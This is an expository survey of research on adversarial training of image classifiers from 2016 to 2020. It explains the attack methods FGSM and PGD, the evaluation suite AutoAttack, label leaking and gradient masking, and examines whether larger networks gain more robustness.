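# Model capacity in early adversarial training of image classifiers, 2016 to 2020

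## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and model capacity

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A person usually cannot see the change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that networks misclassify such images far more often than images with much stronger random noise. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples that an attack keeps generating against its current weights. Between 2016 and 2020 several research groups found that this defence worked better in larger networks, and some concluded that it needs more capacity, meaning a network that can represent more complex functions.

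Nearly all of the evidence comes from three datasets of labelled images. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The most common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. Researchers test on its 50,000 validation images because the organisers never released the test labels.

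The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may move up or down. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ε is given in steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, so ε = 8 means 8/255, about 3% of the range. For MNIST, the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the usual budget is 0.3, or 30% of the range. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily after changes this large. A budget on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to difficulty on another.

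Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and ε.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one for each pixel and colour. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, changing a single value moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the little shifts point the same way:

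3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.017. They would not change the classification of an image with a score of 0.9, but an attacker pushing the score down would.

This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear model's output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same. When they attacked a linear model for classifying handwritten 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

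Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are close to linear around each image. That part of the argument has held up less well. A deep network with standard units is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial example crosses more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. The sum above shows how a small budget can do large damage, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

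### The attacks

Training a network means lowering its loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x the image and y the true label. The loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The algorithm that computes how the loss changes with each weight can also compute how it changes with each pixel. Most attacks use this second gradient, ∇ₓL.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

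x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On a linear classifier this is exactly the attack worked out above, and no attack within the budget can do better.

The least-likely-class step also takes one step, but towards a wrong answer. It picks the class that the model thinks least likely for the image, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that class, hence the minus sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

This formula does not use the true label. This matters because a network trained on FGSM images can learn to identify the true label from the pattern the attack leaves, an effect called label leaking.

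A single step relies on the slope at the original image, and the slope may change long before the budget runs out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. It begins at a random point, x₀, by adding to every pixel a random amount between −ε and ε, and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8. The random start gives each run a different path, which helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

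Taking several gradient steps instead of one makes an attack much stronger. On ordinary ImageNet networks, Kurakin and his co-authors got error rates of 63 to 69% with FGSM, which takes a single step, and above 99% with an iterated least-likely-class attack without a random start. Mądry's group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they could not rule out rare examples with higher loss that PGD never reached.

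### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Some of these images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the measured figure can be too high, especially if the attack is weak, but never too low.

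Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found several faults in the usual PGD test that could make its accuracy figures far too high. Testers had to choose a fixed step size, and a poor choice made the attack much weaker. The standard loss, cross-entropy, was also a problem. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but makes the network so confident that the gradient PGD relies on rounds to zero, which is a form of gradient masking. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 79.67% under PGD with the standard loss but 41.16% under a version whose loss ignores the scale of the scores. Most papers also used only PGD or something weaker, so a defence that happened to defeat PGD passed.

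AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using the standard loss and the other a scale-free loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

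Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The adversarially trained models from Mądry's group fell much less, from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Older PGD figures for adversarial training therefore somewhat overstate robustness, by about three points in the CIFAR-10 case, but the robustness is real. A difference of one or two points between two network sizes under PGD is less reliable.

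AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack results as the robust accuracies of 98 CIFAR-10 models. But AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts.

### Training against an attack, and what it costs

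Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimization is training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, PGD produces adversarial versions, and the network takes one ordinary training step on them with their true labels. PGD then attacks the next batch using the updated weights.

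If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which PGD only approximates and FGSM approximates more crudely. Training methods also vary in how many clean images they keep. Mądry's group trained only on attacked images, while Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each batch with attacked images and gave that half less weight.

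Each of the K steps of the attack needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is about as much computation as one ordinary training step. The weight update needs another forward and backward pass, so the rule of thumb is that training with a K-step attack takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack. That is 6.9 times as long, compared with the eight times expected from the rule.

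The rule slightly overestimates because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count an ordinary training step as three forward passes and an attack step as two. By that count, seven attack steps plus a weight update take as much computation as 17 forward passes, or 5.7 times an ordinary step. The measured time falls between this estimate and the rule's. The multiplier applies to the computation the network already needs, which is probably one reason the early experiments compared only a handful of sizes.

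### Capacity

Capacity is how complex a function a network can represent. These experiments measure it indirectly, by width (the number of filters or units in each layer), depth (the number of layers) or the number of parameters (adjustable weights).

Width and depth add parameters at different rates. In a typical convolutional layer, each filter has a separate 3 × 3 set of weights for every input channel. With 64 input channels and 64 filters, the layer has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. Doubling the width of every layer doubles both numbers, so this layer then has 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights, four times as many. For a whole network the factor is only roughly four, because the numbers of colour channels at the input and classes at the output don't change. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists a 40-layer network at four widths, each double the last, with 0.6, 2.2,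 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters.

Deepening a network adds fewer parameters than widening it by the same factor, since doubling the depth only about doubles the parameter count. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNets show the difference (the name gives the depth and then the widening factor). WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million parameters. Roughly tripling its depth, to WideResNet-82-4, gives 20 million, while tripling its width, to WideResNet-28-12, gives 53 million. "More capacity" can therefore refer to quite different changes, depending on whether an experiment widens a network or deepens it.

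A parameter count also does not indicate which function training will find, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough, so it can in principle represent a robust one, but ordinary training does nothing to favor that function.

The same paper contains an early hint that network size affects ordinary and adversarial training differently. On MNIST, a network with 240 units per layer had a clean test error of 0.94% after ordinary training. Enlarging it to 1,600 units per layer raised the error to 1.14% because the network overfitted. With adversarial training on FGSM images, the smaller network reached 0.84% and the larger one averaged 0.78%. This evidence is limited because Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training, and because the errors were measured on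 clean images.

Mądry's group claimed in 2017 that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary between classes has to become more complicated. Larger networks usually do better in ordinary training too. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's series, the clean test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.85% to 4.66% as the network widened. Testing the claim therefore requires showing that extra size helps more under attack than without one, not just that larger networks are more robust.

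The word "needs" can also mean several things. It can mean that a larger network fits the attacked training images better, which can be measured by the training loss. It can mean that a larger network is more robust on new images. A better fit does not guarantee this, because the robust generalisation gap (robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images) can widen as the fit improves. It can also mean that robust classification requires a more complex function, whatever the training method. This last claim is about the task itself, so a small network's failure to train does not prove it.

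## Inception v3 on ImageNet, 2016: deeper and wider networks

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet, after earlier researchers had tried it only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues also varied the network's size, adding layers in one experiment and changing the number of filters in every layer in the other.

Their network was Inception v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It has 42 layers and slightly under 25 million parameters. Most of the layers are in ten "Inception blocks", each of which runs several short chains of convolutions in parallel and joins their outputs. With ordinary training, its first choice among the 1,000 classes is correct for about 78% of clean ImageNet images.

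### The training procedure

At each training step, each of 50 machines read 32 images, attacked 16 of them using the network's current weights, and replaced those originals with the attacked versions. The combined 1,600 images were then used for one update to the weights. Kurakin's group found it important that every batch contain both original and attacked images. They connected this with batch normalisation, which Inception v3 uses to rescale the values inside the network by their average and spread over the batch.

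The attacked images counted for less than the clean ones. With m images in a batch, k of them attacked, the loss was

Loss = ( Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(attacked images) ) / ( (m − k) + λk )

with m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3. The denominator is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, of which the attacked images contribute 4.8. They therefore carried only 23% of the weight, although they made up half the batch.

The perturbation budget, ε, also varied. When Kurakin and colleagues trained with a fixed ε, the network became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε for every attacked image. They used a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16, so half of the attacked images have an ε below about 5 and only 28% have one above 8. Few have an ε near 16, the largest budget in the tests.

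The networks were trained with the least-likely-class step. The group had compared several one-step attacks and found that training on any of them gave some robustness to all the others, while training on random noise did not help. The least-likely-class step was among the best for combined clean and robust accuracy. Training with FGSM appeared to give higher accuracy under attack, but label leaking had inflated its scores.

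Kurakin et al. also tested how many of the 32 images in each training batch to attack. With 4, accuracy was 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% under attack at ε = 16. With 16, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. Attacking all 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4, so they chose 16.

Training began with 10,000 steps on clean images alone, which let the group start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Training ended at around 150,000 steps, when accuracy had stopped rising. At 1,600 images a step, that is about 187 passes through the training set.

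### Two extra blocks

For the depth test, Kurakin and colleagues added two Inception blocks to the usual ten. They trained both networks with and without adversarial training, then tested all four on the validation images, using the same one-step attack as in training. They measured these accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
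| Original, standard | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Deeper, standard | 78.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Original, adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Deeper, adversarial | 78.1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

Adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under this attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. Oddly, the network in the third row did better at ε = 8 than at ε = 2. Every change permitted at ε = 2 is also permitted at ε = 8, so accuracy under the worst permitted change can't rise with ε. The one-step attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later attacked the 2016 network with a small random step before the gradient step (*Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2017). Its error at ε = 16 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, a sign of gradient masking.

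The figures can still show whether depth helped against this particular attack. Kurakin's group concluded that deeper models "benefit more" from adversarial training, in both robustness and clean accuracy.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points in the original network and 0.6 points in the deeper one. This difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy near 78% has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, before counting any difference between training runs.

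"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" gives a reason to expect a larger network to lose less clean accuracy. Adversarial training had improved clean accuracy on MNIST, where the network was overfitting, and the paper suggests that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a network from memorising its training data. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their own training images, so a further constraint could do more harm than good. A larger network would be better able to fit the data despite that constraint. Consistent with this account, switching off dropout and label smoothing, two ordinary regularisers, raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 1.5 points, about as much as the extra blocks did. But reducing weight decay, a third regulariser, lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

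Whether the deeper network was more robust depends on how the two networks are compared. One natural measure is the gap between a network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. At ε = 2, this gap was 4.1 points for the original network and 2.7 for the deeper one, which supports the paper's conclusion. The deeper network also had the smaller gap at ε = 4 and ε = 8, but at ε = 16 the gap was 3.7 points for both.

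Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by fewer points in the deeper network than in the original, so the deeper network did not "benefit more from adversarial training" in that sense. At ε = 2 the gain was 42.7 points for the original network and 41.9 for the deeper one, and at ε = 16 it was 44.4 and 42.8. The gain was also smaller for the deeper network at the two budgets in between. At every budget, the extra blocks raised accuracy under attack more with standard training, by 2 to 3 points, than with adversarial training.

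This second comparison is somewhat unfair to the deeper network. Adversarial training had already brought the original network to within about four points of its clean accuracy, so two extra blocks could not add much more, while the network with standard training had nearly 50 points to gain. Still, a result that reverses between two reasonable measures is weak support for a general claim about depth.

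Chance differences between training runs also make the benefit of depth harder to judge. For other experiments in the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues trained the original-size network three times on batches in which half the images were attacked, and its accuracy at ε = 16 was 73.9%, 74.5% and 75.4%. Some minor settings may have differed between these runs, but the spread of 1.5 points is three times the half point that the deeper network gained at this budget, and two of the three runs matched or beat the deeper network. At ε = 2 the three runs gave 73.5%, 73.8% and 74.6%, all below the deeper network's 75.4%. The advantage from depth is therefore fairly credible at small budgets, but there is no good evidence for it at ε = 16.

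### From half to twice the width

Adding blocks changes several features of a network at once, so Kurakin and colleagues ran what they considered a more controlled test. They kept the layout of Inception v3 and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ, between 0.5 and 2.

The parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the networks in the test ranged from about 6 million parameters to about 100 million, a sixteenfold difference.

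For each ρ the group trained one network with adversarial training and one without. Clean accuracy kept rising with ρ, though more slowly at the larger sizes. A wider network might therefore do better under attack simply because it is a better classifier. To allow for this, they measured robustness by a ratio:

accuracy ratio = accuracy on attacked images / accuracy on clean images

A ratio of 1 means that the attack does no damage on balance. A ratio above 1 means that the attack improves the network's accuracy, which should not happen but can result from label leaking. In the depth test, the adversarially trained networks had ratios of 0.947 (original) and 0.965 (deeper) at ε = 2. At ε = 16 the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.952 and 0.953.

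A ratio can also mislead, because it rises if clean accuracy falls. A poor classifier with 40% clean accuracy and 38% under attack would score 0.95, about the same as a network with 78% and 74%. This was not a problem here because clean accuracy rose with width, so any increase in the ratio means that accuracy under attack rose proportionally faster.

With standard training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width and lower for narrower or wider networks. The authors suggested that beyond some size the networks begin to overfit "in some respect". This can't have been overfitting in the usual sense, because accuracy on clean test images was still rising with width.

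With adversarial training and one-step attacks, the ratio rose steadily with width and came close to 1 at ρ = 2. The authors could not train networks large enough to find where the rise stops. Under iterative attacks, which take many small steps, the ratio usually rose with width but never came near 1.

The width test is better evidence for the importance of capacity than the depth test. It covers more sizes, keeps the layout fixed, and compares each adversarially trained network with a standard one of the same size. Past a certain width, extra filters made the standard networks less robust relative to their clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks kept improving. One would expect this contrast if adversarial training can use capacity that standard training can't.

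The one-step results don't establish the conclusion on their own, however. A network can score well on them either by becoming robust or by making the one-step attack fail without becoming robust, and extra width could help with both. Tramèr and colleagues argue that networks with high expressive power can learn to make the attack fail in this way.

This objection applies less to the iterative results, but they are harder to interpret. The group published them only as curves, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The group also trained only one network of each kind at each width. A difference of 1.5 points between runs, like the one in the original-size networks, changes the ratio by about 0.02, which could explain some of the exceptions and perhaps some of the trend.

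All of these accuracies are for validation images, and the paper doesn't report them for training images. The experiment can therefore suggest that wider networks are more robust on new images, but it can't show whether they fitted the attacked training images better or generalised better from them.

### The failure against iterative attacks

The ordinary-width network had almost no defence against a stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues tested it with two iterative attacks that moved each pixel by 1 at every step, taking 20 steps at ε = 16 and fewer at smaller budgets. One repeated the least-likely-class step and the other repeated FGSM. Neither used a random start. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

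| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated least-likely-class step | Standard | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Repeated least-likely-class step | Adversarial | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Repeated FGSM | Standard | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Repeated FGSM | Adversarial | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

At ε = 16, repeating the least-likely-class step cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from about 74% to 1.5%. The network with standard training scored 0.7% under the same attack, so adversarial training gained less than one point. Against repeated FGSM, adversarial training made the network slightly less accurate at every ε tested. Accuracy was higher under repeated FGSM than under the repeated least-likely-class attack, but an attacker can choose either method, so robust accuracy at ε = 16 was at most 1.5%.

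At ordinary width, the accuracy ratio under the repeated least-likely-class step was 0.38 at ε = 2 and 0.02 at ε = 16. The ratio at ε = 16 is so low that a wider network could double it and still misclassify nearly every attacked image.

The type of unit in the network also affected these results. In a separate test, the standard unit, which passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, was replaced with a version whose output shrinks again for large inputs. With no extra filters or layers, accuracy under the repeated least-likely-class step rose from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. The test does not show whether the new units made the network more robust at the smaller budget or just made its gradients less useful to the attack.

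The group tried the obvious remedy of training on iterative examples as well. This took a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and clean accuracy fell significantly. They gave no figures for these results. They suggested that robustness to such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

They presented this as a guess and did not report testing it directly by using iterative training in a deeper or wider network. The width experiment gave some support for it, since wider networks tended to do better under iterative attacks, but all of those networks had trained on one-step examples.

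A later attempt with the same architecture seemed to fit the guess. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, again trained Inception v3 on a mix of clean and attacked images, but used PGD, a much stronger attack than the one used to train the 2016 network. They tested it with eight attacks of up to ten steps at ε = 16, each aimed at a particular wrong class. Its lowest accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network, so it still had almost no robustness to these attacks.

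The same paper reports 27.9% after adding a penalty that pushes the network to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked version. That figure is weak evidence that Inception v3 could be robust. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran an attack of up to 1,000 steps on a model that Kannan's group had released, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but told them that the published figure came from other models, which the group had not released.

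Stronger evidence against the guess came at the end of 2018, when Xie, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network, on 30-step PGD examples at ε = 16 (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2018). It was 49.7% accurate under a ten-step attack aimed at random wrong classes. ResNet-101 has less than twice as many parameters as Inception v3, and fewer than the widest network in the 2016 experiment. Ten steps is a weak test, but a 152-layer version with added denoising layers was still 42.6% accurate after 2,000 steps.

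Xie's group put only attacked images in its training batches, whereas the 2016 procedure also included clean ones. Xie and Yuille (2019) later found, in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, that mixing in clean images could cause much of the weakness. The 2016 project and Xie's group also used different architectures and numbers of attack steps, so this comparison alone does not isolate the cause.

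The choice of budget also made the 2016 task harder. Researchers now usually test ImageNet networks at ε = 4, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which covers 21 adversarially trained classifiers. At that budget, *EasyRobust* (2025) reports about 35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network about as large as Inception v3. The 2016 network had 7.5% robust accuracy at the same budget under a much weaker attack. A larger network might have done better, but the size of Inception v3 does not explain its low robust accuracy at this budget.

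## Label leaking: when attacked images become easier to classify

An attack should make images harder to classify. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images and tested it with FGSM, the attack made them easier. The network classified 76.6% of the clean validation images correctly, and 88.7% of the same images after an attack at ε = 8. That is about 6,000 more images out of 50,000. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class step showed no such excess. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

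| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

FGSM is the only one of the two attacks that uses the true label. Kurakin's group concluded that the FGSM perturbation revealed this label, and named the effect label leaking.

### How a perturbation can carry the label

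"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines an image's label as leaked if the model classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies a corresponding attacked image made without it. The definition applies to each image separately, so some labels can leak even when the attack lowers overall accuracy.

A linear classifier with two classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, shows how the label gets into the image. FGSM lowers the score of the true class, so it adds one fixed pattern of pluses and minuses to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7. The perturbation alone therefore reveals the class. The linear classifier cannot use this information, because the pattern pushes its score toward the wrong class. A network with more layers can learn to respond to the pattern separately from the digit.

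In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and his co-authors argued that a single gradient step is still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise it. The effect vanished with attacks that ignore the true label. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce more varied perturbations.

They then re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. The leak was largest at ε = 0.3, where the classifier leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

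For training, the group recommended one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class or a random class. For testing, it advised against FGSM and suggested replacing the true label with the model's predicted class. This only partly solves the problem, because when the model already classifies an image correctly, the predicted class is the true class and the attack is identical to FGSM. The substitution therefore stops the model from gaining on images it would otherwise get wrong, but any inflated accuracy on the rest remains. It also helped little when used in training, giving 43.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 2, compared with 40.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

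*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) argues against the advice not to train on FGSM, and keeps using FGSM because it was the strongest of the three one-step attacks tested. It did the most damage both to an ordinary network and to networks trained on each of the three. But comparing one-step attacks does not show how well the trained network will resist an iterative attack.

### FGSM training at two widths

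Mądry and colleagues saw the effect on CIFAR-10 in 2017. They trained two residual networks on FGSM images at ε = 8, one of them with layers ten times as wide as the other. The accuracies, in per cent, and the final training losses were:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Loss on FGSM training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0115 |
| Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0056 |

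When trained on FGSM images, both networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones but got every PGD image wrong. Against PGD, the same two networks scored 0.8% and 3.5% after ordinary training, and about 45% after training on PGD images. Mądry's group attributed the failure to label leaking, because FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can overfit to them. They thought training on FGSM could still be reasonable at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close to linear and the two attacks therefore find similar examples.

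The wider network was no more robust on new images than the narrower one, though testing only with FGSM would suggest that width helps a great deal. Under that attack, the wider network made about half as many errors, 4.9% compared with 9.1%, and its loss on attacked training images was also about half as large.

The table is weaker evidence that larger networks exploit the flaw more. The wide network was also 2.9 points more accurate on clean images, so much of its gain under FGSM may come from being a better classifier. Its FGSM accuracy exceeded its clean accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the simple network, a small difference between only two networks. Label leaking could still mislead capacity studies, because if extra width helps a network to recognise perturbations, the improvement will look like robustness on a one-step test.

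### Leaking without true labels in training

Label leaking can occur even when the training attack does not use the true label. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step. The network was 92.3% accurate on clean images and 95.2% accurate on FGSM images at ε = 16, but 9.2% accurate under repeated FGSM at ε = 4.

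The 2016 ImageNet results already showed a hint of label leaking. After training on random-class steps, Inception v3 scored 76.5% on FGSM images at ε = 8 and 76.4% on clean images, so the attack did not reduce its accuracy.

Na's group explained label leaking by the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM moves an image in a straight line, in the direction that raises the loss at the clean image. In a 20-layer network, the group compared the gradient at points along this line with the gradient at the clean image, averaging over 128 test images. After adversarial training, the correlation between the two fell faster along the attack's direction than along a random direction. It became slightly negative between about ε = 1 and ε = 3. Where it is negative, moving further along the line tends to lower the loss on the true label, making the image easier to classify. Least-likely-class and FGSM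 images also had similar gradients, which would explain why training on one affects the response to the other. Na's group concluded that label leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training.

The true label still matters in this account, but through the attack used in testing. The same 110-layer network scored 90.7% under the least-likely-class step at ε = 16, below its clean accuracy. Only the attack that used the true label raised accuracy above the clean figure. The gradient explanation predicts this difference, because FGSM moves an image towards its true class when it overshoots, while the least-likely-class step moves it away from one unlikely class and towards no class in particular.

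The two explanations are compatible, because a network that had learned to recognise the FGSM pattern would also have a loss that falls along the attack's path. However, the correlation dipped only slightly below zero, and Na's group offered the dip as a possible reason for the leak without testing whether removing it would stop the leak.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues gave a more general reason why one-step training goes wrong. Training on FGSM images replaces the worst-case loss with the loss at a single point:

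min_θ E[ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

The attacked image x_FGSM depends on the weights θ, so changing the weights also changes the attack. Training can make this loss small in two ways. The network can become robust, so that even the worst allowed change causes little loss:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

Or the attack can become bad at finding that worst change:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

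Tramèr's group called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points to them. They expected it in networks with high expressive power, presumably because the loss has to curve sharply near each image.

They found this curvature in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on least-likely-class steps. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. On the adversarially trained network, the gradient at the clean image was a worse first step than a random one. Two gradient steps caused 58.3% errors, while a random step followed by one gradient step caused 64.8%. On the ordinary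 network, the two gradient steps worked better, causing 86.3% errors compared with 80.0%.

One-step perturbations made with the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made with an ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only learned to resist one-step perturbations, the ones made with it should have fooled other networks just as often.

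Kurakin's group did not use the true label to generate this network's adversarial training images, and its accuracy under the least-likely-class step stayed below its clean accuracy. Gradient masking still occurred. Avoiding the true label prevents the most obvious symptom, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, but it does not make one-step results, including those of the 2016 width test, trustworthy.

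As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the attacked images with other, already trained networks. The weights of those networks are fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken their attacks. For Inception v3, they used two or three outside networks besides the network itself. They then tested the trained model with perturbations from networks not used in training. The highest error rate under any of these attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. The one-step attack also regained some strength, reaching 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss.

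The improvement did not extend to iterative attacks computed using the network's own weights, where error rates stayed about as high as before. Na's group also tried ensemble training on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 16 fell from 95.2% to 72.9%, so it no longer exceeded clean accuracy. Accuracy under repeated FGSM at ε = 4 rose modestly, from 9.2% to 21.1%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

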